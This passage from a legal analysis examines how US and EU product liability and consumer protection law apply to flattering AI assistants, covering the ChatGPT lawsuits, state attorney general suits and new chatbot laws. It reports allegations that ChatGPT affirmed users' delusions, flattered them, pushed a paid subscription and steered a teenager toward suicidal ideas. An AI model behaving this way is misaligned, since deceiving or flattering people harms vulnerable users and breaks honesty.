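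Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is probably a weaker defence for developers of AI assistants than for social media companies. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a Facebook user's post, but an assistant's answers come from the developer's own model. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect content an AI system generates. A developer could still invoke it where an assistant repeats someone else's web page, or argue that everything the model writes derives from other people's text. That last argument would greatly broaden the law's protection, since most human authors also learned to write from other people's text.

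Even social media companies have recently had limited success using Section 230 as a defence. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* describes a November 2025 ruling in which Judge Kuhl distinguished features for publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from others such as the timing of notifications, which it might not.

The last defence is that nobody designed the assistant's answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that when a generative AI system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". The National Law Review suggests that the usual analysis of design defects and safer alternatives may not fit these models, because no particular line of code produces a particular answer.

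This is a real difficulty for someone who has to explain a single sentence, but much less of one for someone who has to explain a tendency. OpenAI could not have traced each compliment to a number inside GPT-4o, but it could identify changes in training that had probably made the model more flattering, and it could measure the difference between versions. A drug company can likewise be liable for a side effect it can't fully explain, if trials show that the drug causes it. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, claimants may learn what the developer had tried and what each option would have cost.

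### The lawsuits in December 2026

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents also suggest a safer design, alleging that OpenAI has technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

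On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined twelve lawsuits, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) and paused all challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the group. The lawyers who had asked to combine the cases alleged that ChatGPT had several defects, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", a memory that stored intimate details, and human-like mannerisms. OpenAI supported combining the cases, but the Raines opposed it.

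The group has grown quickly, and in July lawyers told the court that it could grow from about two dozen cases to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft is also a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Published reports on the proceeding mention no decision yet on whether the complaints describe a valid legal claim, and no jury has heard any of the cases, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what ChatGPT did to its users are still allegations.

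*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. Eight states sued the same day, mainly over claims about safety, which the next section covers. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the private plaintiffs, says two of them developed psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. A third case concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

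If that account is accurate, the main fault in his case may not have been flattery, because the chatbot introduced the ideas itself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit that raises the same question. A woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Correcting sycophancy would help only if ChatGPT went along with her wish to stop taking it, not if it simply gave bad medical advice, and the conversation logs should show which happened.

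After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, their estates sued separately, hers in state court and his in federal court. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the claim over Soelberg's death while the state court considered the claim over his mother's. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

Juries have got further with social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of similar lawsuits in favour of a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the jury concluded Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America.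 Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) says that half of the award was compensation and half punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%.

On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to order a new trial (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), so a higher court could still overturn the verdict. In the federal litigation, the companies settled the first school district's case before trial (Daily Journal, *States' social media addiction case against Meta set for Oakland trial*, May 2026). Another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October (Euronews, *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms*, 2026).

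The K.G.M. verdict is encouraging for people suing OpenAI, because it shows that jurors will blame a company for how it designed a digital service. But it doesn't show that flattery is a defect, because K.G.M. complained of compulsive use that began in childhood, while most of the ChatGPT cases depend on what the assistant told someone over weeks or months.

### The European directive and the AI LEAD Act

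European Union legislation has settled some of the points that American judges are still debating. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must have national rules in place by then. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

| Question | United States | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Judges disagree | Yes, including AI systems that people use online |
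| Is psychological injury covered? | Many states restrict claims without physical injury | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Is the maker liable for later updates? | Unsettled for hosted software | Yes, while updates are within its control, and also for missing safety updates |
| Who has to prove the defect? | Usually the claimant, with some help in California | The claimant, but courts can presume a defect in very complex cases |
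| Can people recover lost savings alone? | Generally not | No |

The rule on updates matters most for a known flaw. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update the manufacturer controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that still runs an assistant could therefore be liable for leaving a dangerous flaw uncorrected. The law also treats a substantially updated product as newly marketed, so a major retraining in 2027 could bring an older assistant under the new rules.

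The directive also helps claimants get evidence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This could help someone who has a damaging conversation log but no access to the training data.

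Whether a flattering answer makes software defective is still open to argument. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case under the older directive, a reader kept grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health column had mistakenly said hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could cite that case and argue that an assistant's answers are information. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that keeps producing such answers. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude most of the harm a conversational one can do.

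European law also determines which company is liable. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and the maker of a defective component can be liable as well. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A deployer that retrains an open-weight model to be more flattering could easily fall under this rule. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

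US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes mental anguish and highly offensive distortion of a person's behaviour, so it might cover some manipulation that current product law does not. Congress has not passed the bill, and the current lawsuits depend on existing law.

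### Losses that product law misses

In the earlier cost example, flattery led 500,000 people a year into decisions that cost each of them $200. None of them could bring an ordinary product claim, since they lost only money. Even if the law allowed such claims, hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $200. If 1% sued and won, the developer would pay $1 million, far less than the $20 million it would cost to retrain the model. The developer would save money by leaving the flaw alone, although retraining would prevent $50 million in losses.

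Class actions combine many small claims into one case, but they are poorly suited to claims about an assistant's flattery because each user got different answers, relied on them to a different extent and might have made the same decision anyway. OpenAI's terms for US users have also sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, though users could opt out soon after signing up.

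Some harm cannot be valued in money, and no court would hear a product claim over a friendship that weakened because an assistant discouraged an apology. If assistants made the judgment of hundreds of millions of people slightly worse, the total damage could exceed that from all the injuries in the San Francisco cases, and none of those people would know they had been affected.

Grave cases can still lead to corrections that benefit everyone, since four awards the size of K.G.M.'s would cost more than the retraining in the example. But a developer worried about such awards would probably focus on the conversations most likely to lead to them. It might train its model to recognise a suicidal teenager and to refuse to discuss stopping medication, but leave it praising business plans and taking the user's side in arguments. A settlement may not achieve even that unless it requires a change to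 the assistant.

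## Applying consumer protection law

Consumer protection law lets a public authority ask for such a change directly, without waiting for someone to have a stroke and prove what caused it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general can usually enforce. The federal definition of an unfair practice covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so an authority can rely on test results as well as evidence of past harm.

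Consumer protection law also covers purely financial losses, which product liability leaves out. An authority can combine the $200 losses of 500,000 people into one case. OpenAI's arbitration clause doesn't prevent this, because the state never agreed to the terms of use.

The FTC has fewer remedies than the states. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of getting refunds. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. At that maximum, 2,000 violations would cost as much as the $20 million retraining in the earlier example. A court would first have to decide whether to count violations by advertisement, user or answer.

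### Deception

The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception sets out three elements:

1. A company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people choose the product or how they use it.

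The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. Texas claims even wider powers. According to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), the state reads its law as covering deceptive practices that no consumer relied on, and an old or obscure statement can be enough.

A developer would face a strong deception case if it advertised "an honest second opinion" while its own tests showed that the assistant usually endorses the user's side of a quarrel, because people who want advice care whether it is honest. Merely calling the assistant "helpful" would be too vague a claim to prove false.

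Silence about a known flaw may be unfair without being deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors whose hot fuel could spray out and catch fire when the driver loosened the fuel cap. The company knew of the danger for years before it mailed a warning to owners. The Commission found this silence unfair. It did not find it deceptive, because there had been only about a dozen serious accidents among some 1.3 million tractors, and it decided that silence about such a rare danger had not misled buyers about whether the tractors were fit for use.

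Even a successful deception case may leave the assistant unchanged, because the developer can drop the misleading claim instead of retraining the model. Such cases can also put developers that publish their goals at a disadvantage. OpenAI's Model Spec lists avoiding sycophancy among the assistant's defaults, so an attorney general could argue that OpenAI broke a promise if its assistant is sycophantic. A developer that publishes no such goal has made no promise to break. Authorities could reduce this problem by charging only developers that knew their assistant fell short of a published goal and did not disclose it.

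The main advantage of a deception claim is that it avoids much of the argument over whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. The claim concerns how OpenAI described ChatGPT, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

### Unfairness and the workaround defence

An unfairness claim can deal with the flaw itself, whatever the company said about it. Since 1994, a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 45(n), has set three requirements:

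1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. This usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to a great many people can be enough, but emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury. The cost of preventing it counts here too.

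The second requirement determines whether a workaround excuses the company. The FTC said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that it mostly expects consumers to look after themselves, but that it steps in when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

To stay safe, Harvester's customers only had to leave the fuel cap closed while the tractor was hot. Many farmers knew that opening it was bad practice, but they didn't know that burning fuel could shoot out at them. The Commission held that people can reasonably avoid a danger only if they understand both how to take a precaution and why it is necessary. By that standard, a user who knows how to word a neutral question can't reasonably avoid flattery if she doesn't know that her wording affects the advice.

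In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court considered Neovi's website Qchex, which let people create and send cheques without properly verifying that they owned the account. Fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' accounts. The court held that an injury is reasonably avoidable only if consumers had "a free and informed choice", and these victims had none, since many had never heard of Qchex. Banks refunded some of them, but getting a refund took time and trouble, so the injury remained. The court also held Neovi responsible even though other people had committed the fraud.

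*Neovi* is useful in cases about flattery because the victims in that case were not the company's customers. If an assistant encourages a man to withdraw money from a business he shares with a partner, the partner can lose money too, and she can't change the settings on his account.

In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), children ran up charges inside apps that Amazon had listed as free, often without entering a password. Amazon pointed out that parents could have turned on parental controls. A federal judge ruled for the FTC, because parents had no reason to look for a control over purchases they didn't know were possible. However, the judge refused to order Amazon to change its future conduct, since it had already changed its practices. The FTC had likewise issued no order against Harvester, which had by then warned its customers. A developer that corrects its assistant before judgment may therefore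 avoid an order. This is a concern when the flaw can return in the next model.

Companies sometimes win on this point. In *Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada* (2012), a man complained about a credit card's annual fee. The appeals court found that he could have avoided it, because the terms he accepted disclosed the fee and he could have cancelled the card in time to get it back. The fee was a fixed sum that appeared on his bill, whereas the harm from flattery is disclosed in neither the terms nor the answer and may not become apparent until the shop has failed.

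Two more recent cases concern manipulative design, often called dark patterns. In December 2022, Epic Games settled FTC claims about its game Fortnite. The FTC alleged that Epic had exposed children to harassment by turning on voice and text chat with strangers by default, although its own staff had urged it to change this. Epic later added an off switch, but the FTC said players had trouble finding it. The settlement required Epic to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers and to pay $245 million in refunds, mainly over a confusing button layout that led to accidental purchases. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had steered people into Prime subscriptions and made cancelling difficult. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

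The two settlements show that an authority can obtain a new default or a redesigned screen as well as money. But neither is a ruling on what counts as unfair, and the Prime case relied largely on a separate statute about online subscriptions.

### A flattering default with a "candid" setting

Suppose an assistant flatters users unless they turn on a setting called "candid". The developer's tests show that, by default, the assistant often approves risky plans without examining them. The resulting harm to users' savings and health could count as substantial injury, even if the average loss is only 20 cents. Damage to a friendship probably wouldn't, so flattery in advice about personal conflicts would be harder to challenge.

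Whether users can reasonably avoid the injury depends on how the developer offers the setting. No court has decided such a case, but the precedents suggest these answers:

| How the developer offers "candid" | Can users reasonably avoid the harm? |
|---|---|
| Off by default, in a menu it never mentions | No, because they have no reason to look for it |
| Off by default, with a notice that answers may be too agreeable | Probably not, because they can't tell which answers to distrust |
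| As a choice at first use, with examples of both kinds of advice | Probably, if they understand the examples |
| On by default, with an option for more encouragement | Yes, unless the setting doesn't work |

The developer would argue that adults can find the setting in a menu themselves. But in the experiments described earlier, most people didn't notice flattery even when they had just used a less flattering version. A court that followed *International Harvester* would ask whether users understood why they needed the setting. If hardly anyone turned it on, the developer could say that people prefer the default, so an authority should have evidence of what users understood as well as how many switched.

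A setting called "candid" has to change the advice as well as the tone. If it only removes compliments, the name could itself be deceptive.

If the setting does work, it weakens the developer's defence on costs and benefits. The developer has shown that it can make the assistant candid, so it can hardly claim that doing so is too difficult or expensive. Its best remaining argument would be that a candid default would drive away people whom the assistant helps in other ways. A trial with real users could measure how many of them would leave.

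### The FTC's inquiry and the attorneys general's letter

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children in September 2025. The agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from people's engagement. It used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still help it establish what a company knew and when.

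State officials have been more direct. On 9 December, the Attorneys General (2025) of 42 states and other US jurisdictions wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and makers of companion apps such as Replika. The officials warned that allowing such outputs might break laws on warnings, defective products and unfair or deceptive practices. They also said developers must keep looking for harmful outputs and correcting them after release.

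They call these outputs dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy". California's privacy law uses very similar words, but it defines a dark pattern as a kind of user interface, such as a misleading button. The letter relies on *DarkBench*, a 2025 research paper that tests models for six manipulative behaviours, including sycophancy, to extend the idea to an assistant's answers. A court might find the paper persuasive, but it is not a legal authority. An attorney general doesn't need the label, because any practice that meets the three requirements is unfair.

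The letter contains 16 demands. Those that bear most directly on flattery would have each company:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before release, publish the results and allow independent audits
- train the people who rate answers in the company's policy on sycophancy
- keep revenue targets out of decisions about safety, and name executives responsible for it
- recall a model if the company can't stop the dangerous outputs
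- publish incidents, complaint statistics and the changes made to training in response
- tell users who may have received a harmful answer
- show a permanent warning on the screen where people type

The demand for a warning is the least promising, because warning banners barely changed people's judgment in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. Publishing the changes to training would be more useful, because outsiders could check whether a company had tried to correct the behaviour described in the complaint. But the officials set no maximum rate of sycophancy, so a company could adopt all 16 measures and still have a sycophantic assistant.

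They asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025), to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The companies were to email their replies to four officials, and the letter didn't require them to make the replies public. The letter has no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but it can help in a later case by showing that a company had been warned. The law firm Fox Rothschild advised deployers to pay attention to the letter too, because they could be liable for what an assistant tells their customers even if they didn't develop the assistant.

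Six months later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena covers sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. The subpoena could give the states internal tests and engagement experiments that outsiders can't get.

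### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. It alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms users and draws them deeper into delusions. It describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to prolong conversations, because longer conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions.

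The main example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and came to believe that he had broken modern cryptography with ChatGPT's help. He asked several times whether his theory was real or ChatGPT was role-playing, and it assured him that the theory was real. It also told him he needed a paid subscription to continue the work, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. If the account is accurate, Brooks checked as a cautious user should, and the assistant's answers misled him. His case is the complaint's best evidence that users cannot reasonably avoid the harm.

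Other evidence is weaker. The complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but this ratio means little unless someone checks how often the users were right. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and links that version to several deaths, including Adam Raine's. OpenAI was describing the update of late April 2025, which came after Adam's death on 11 April. GPT-4o may well have flattered him before the update, but Florida needs evidence about the version he used.

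Florida is also trying to prove more than it needs to. An unfair practice doesn't have to be deliberate, so the state could accept OpenAI's explanation that the flattery was a mistake in training and still argue that OpenAI left too much of it in place. The complaint weighs the harms against "any benefits of ChatGPT use", but hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful for things that have nothing to do with flattery. It would be easier to compare the flattering ChatGPT with a less flattering one.

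Florida says in its complaint that people can't avoid the harms because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about them. OpenAI could respond by adding a prominent warning. Florida would have a stronger argument if it said that users can't recognise flattery in a particular answer even when they know ChatGPT sometimes flatters.

The complaint's list of specific unfair practices also omits sycophancy. The closest items are a false appearance of human emotion and features that promote compulsive use. OpenAI could correct both and still have an assistant that approves bad plans, so a court order that followed the list might not require the company to fix sycophancy.

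Florida may face an easier legal test than the FTC. The complaint relies on a Florida Supreme Court decision under which a practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical or substantially injurious to consumers. That resembles the test the FTC used before it adopted a narrower one. But at least one Florida appeals court has since applied the narrower test, so the state would be wise to prove all three federal requirements.

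*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, restrict the company's use of children's data, and order penalties and refunds. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built protections for minors into its products, including parental tools and a system that predicts users' ages. This response does not address claims about adults such as Brooks.

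### Nine more states, and the example of Meta

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own court. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when it knew of the dangers. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to keep them using its models. They also complain about unrelated matters, such as AI agents that commit computer crimes.

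*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, says the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

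Texas followed on 23 October with a suit that repeats some of Florida's accusations almost word for word. Texas wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for every new model (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Of all the remedies the states have requested, the approval requirement comes closest to a permanent test for whether corrected flaws return. But an evaluator can't judge a new model consistently until someone has decided what to measure and what result is good enough.

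With suits in ten states, OpenAI could face conflicting orders about the same model. It could give the model different instructions for each state's users, but adopting the strictest workable standard everywhere would probably be simpler. A judge in one state could then influence how ChatGPT talks to people who have no say in that state's politics.

The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act, after the state argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children while knowing they were not. A judge ordered a further $567 million in relief in August, according to Platformer. That month, Meta also agreed to settle claims that it had designed its products to addict children, which could cost it up to $18 billion, or 900 times the cost of retraining in the earlier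 example. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the new suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

Like K.G.M.'s lawsuit, these cases were about children and compulsive use rather than flattering advice to adults. But they show that states can make it very expensive to ignore a known problem.

### Willing users, political motives and vague standards

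The FTC has long refused to treat offended taste as a substantial injury, so OpenAI could rightly argue that a manner people enjoy isn't one. The injury has to be what follows from bad advice, such as lost savings or a missed dose of medicine. People's enjoyment of the conversation doesn't cancel that harm, just as children's enjoyment of the apps didn't excuse Amazon's charges.

Users' preferences matter when they know what they are choosing. An authority should therefore ask users what they believed they were getting, and be prepared to drop the case if most understood that it was flattery.

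The charge of political motive has some basis. All of the eight states in the October group except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI while running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot Grok, while California had opened an investigation. Federal enforcement changes with politics too. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed on the AI writing service Rytr a year earlier, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

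But politicians in both parties are concerned about flattery. Democrats and Republicans jointly led the December 2025 letter, and six of the ten states that have sued OpenAI signed it. New York and California, both with Democratic attorneys general, lead the investigation behind the subpoena. A prosecutor's motives also don't make the evidence false, though they matter more to the choice of target. Cheng and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several companies, so suing only OpenAI would leave most of the problem in place and could help its rivals. An authority can respond to accusations of favouritism by running the same test on every large assistant and publishing the results before it sues.

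Legal fees can also distort a case. Iowa asked permission to hire a private law firm for its OpenAI investigation and pay it a contingent fee, which depends on the outcome. Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, called this cost effective and in the public interest. The arrangement lets a small office take on a very large company, but if the fee is a share of the money recovered, the lawyers have more reason to seek a large payment than a better model.

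Vagueness is the most serious legal problem. The letter from the attorneys general defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include an ordinary mistake about a train timetable. It defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which nobody can measure directly. A company that wanted to comply would have trouble knowing when it had done enough.

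Courts have been fairly tolerant of vague standards when deciding whether a company broke the law. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel group whose computer systems had been hacked three times argued that the FTC had never told it what security it needed. A federal appeals court ruled that the statute gave the company fair notice that it had to weigh the likely harm against the cost of better protection. A developer with its own test results and a published goal of avoiding sycophancy has at least as much notice.

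Courts are stricter about how specific an order must be. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because no judge could tell from it what the laboratory had to do. An order telling OpenAI to make ChatGPT reasonably candid would have the same defect.

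## Writing a requirement and checking that the correction was made

To tell whether a company has obeyed an order to reduce flattery, a judge needs to know which behaviour the order covers, how to test for it and what result counts as a pass. Most measures proposed by lawmakers and campaigners don't specify these things. They consist of warnings, reports and audits, which give the public more information about an assistant but don't oblige anyone to change it.

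### What a rule can demand

The table starts with the lightest demand and ends with the heaviest.

| Demand | Main cost to the company | Who can check it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the flaw | Very little | Anyone | Use vague wording that people ignore |
| Published test results | Staff and computing time | Researchers who can rerun the test | Pick easy questions, or change the test every year |
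| Outside audit | Fees, and access to confidential records | The auditor and whoever reads the report | Hire a lenient auditor or limit what it examines |
| Incident reports | Staff to read and sort complaints | An authority that also receives complaints | Define "incident" narrowly |
| Safe default | Retraining, and perhaps some lost users | Anyone with a new account | Change only the tone, or keep urging users to switch back |
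| Deadline for correction | Delays to other work | An authority that tests before and after | Dispute when it learned of the flaw |
| Recall | Lost features and angry customers | Anyone, if the company hosts the model | Keep selling the model through other products |

Disclosure, test results, audits and incident reports lead to a correction only if they embarrass the company or give someone grounds to sue. These measures needn't be expensive. If two people each spent six minutes grading each of 1,000 test conversations, the work would cost $8,000 at $40 an hour. An audit costs more, because the auditor also has to examine records and question staff.

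Georgetown Law (2025) published 17 such measures in November 2025, proposed by three former senior officials from the FTC or the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They think companies are unlikely to adopt the measures voluntarily, because many could reduce revenue. Under the proposals, companies would publish the results of sycophancy tests before each release and submit to audits that government agencies carry out or at least review. Companies would also keep a public log of incidents and respond to the most dangerous answers within, for example, 24 hours. They would notify users who had received harmful flattery, much as the period-tracking app Flo had to do after an FTC case about sharing health data.

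The strongest measure on the list is a full product recall if the company can't stop dangerous sycophancy. But the list includes little about ordinary corrections. It sets no maximum rate of sycophancy and no deadline for a company to fix a flaw it has found.

OpenAI's published figures on conversations that showed signs of psychosis or self-harm have been criticised because the company described its method only briefly and warned that later figures might not be comparable. A rule can keep results comparable by fixing the test in advance and requiring the company to retest the old version of the assistant if the test changes.

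Incident reports are good at revealing crises but poor at revealing everyday flattery, because people who don't notice it don't complain.

A deadline should depend on the remedy. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but retraining and testing a model take much longer. An authority might allow a week to withdraw an update that introduced a flaw, and three months to retrain a model that has always had it. Counting the time from the date of a written notice avoids an argument about when the company first knew about the flaw.

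US courts have not recognised a general duty to recall products, so a recall usually requires a statute or an official order. A recall is reasonable when a flaw endangers lives or arrived with an update the company can undo. For a milder flaw that every version shares, such as being too agreeable, a recall would take a useful product away from hundreds of millions of people.

### The laws in force in December 2026

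California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the company offering such a chatbot to have a procedure to stop it producing suicidal content. The company must also say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not address flattery. An earlier version required regular independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law does not.

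New York's current law on AI companions is similar. Companies can't offer one without a procedure for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address signs of suicidal thoughts, according to New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). At the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, they must also notify users, in writing or aloud, that they are "not communicating with a human", according to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026).

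It isn't clear how far SB 243 covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may have to rely on subjective judgments, such as whether a chatbot's repeated contact with a customer counts as sustained. Even a company that both laws clearly cover can comply while its assistant approves every plan that adults describe to it.

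Three newer state laws mention praise or flattery. All are meant to protect minors, and none had taken effect by December 2026.

| Law | Takes effect | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Excessive praise, as a way of prolonging an emotional relationship |
| New York, S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | "Flattery or sycophancy" |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | Praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context" |

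Washington's governor signed HB 2225 in March 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. An earlier version of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, refers to "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that the enacted law still lists excessive praise among the manipulative techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. If a court reads the law as covering only praise that was designed, a developer could argue that the praise was an unintended side effect of training.

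New York's law is broader. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, except tools such as customer-service bots that can't discuss anything else. ChatGPT and Claude would almost certainly fall under it. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each flattering message as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 800 messages would equal the $20 million cost of retraining in the earlier example.

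But the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The state's attorney general can issue regulations, and those would be the obvious place to define the terms and set a test.

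Other parts of the New York law could make an assistant less helpful to the same teenagers. The law bars answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for one, so an honest "I think this plan is a mistake" could be a violation. It also bars unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A cautious company might therefore make its assistant cold with a boy who has just described being bullied.

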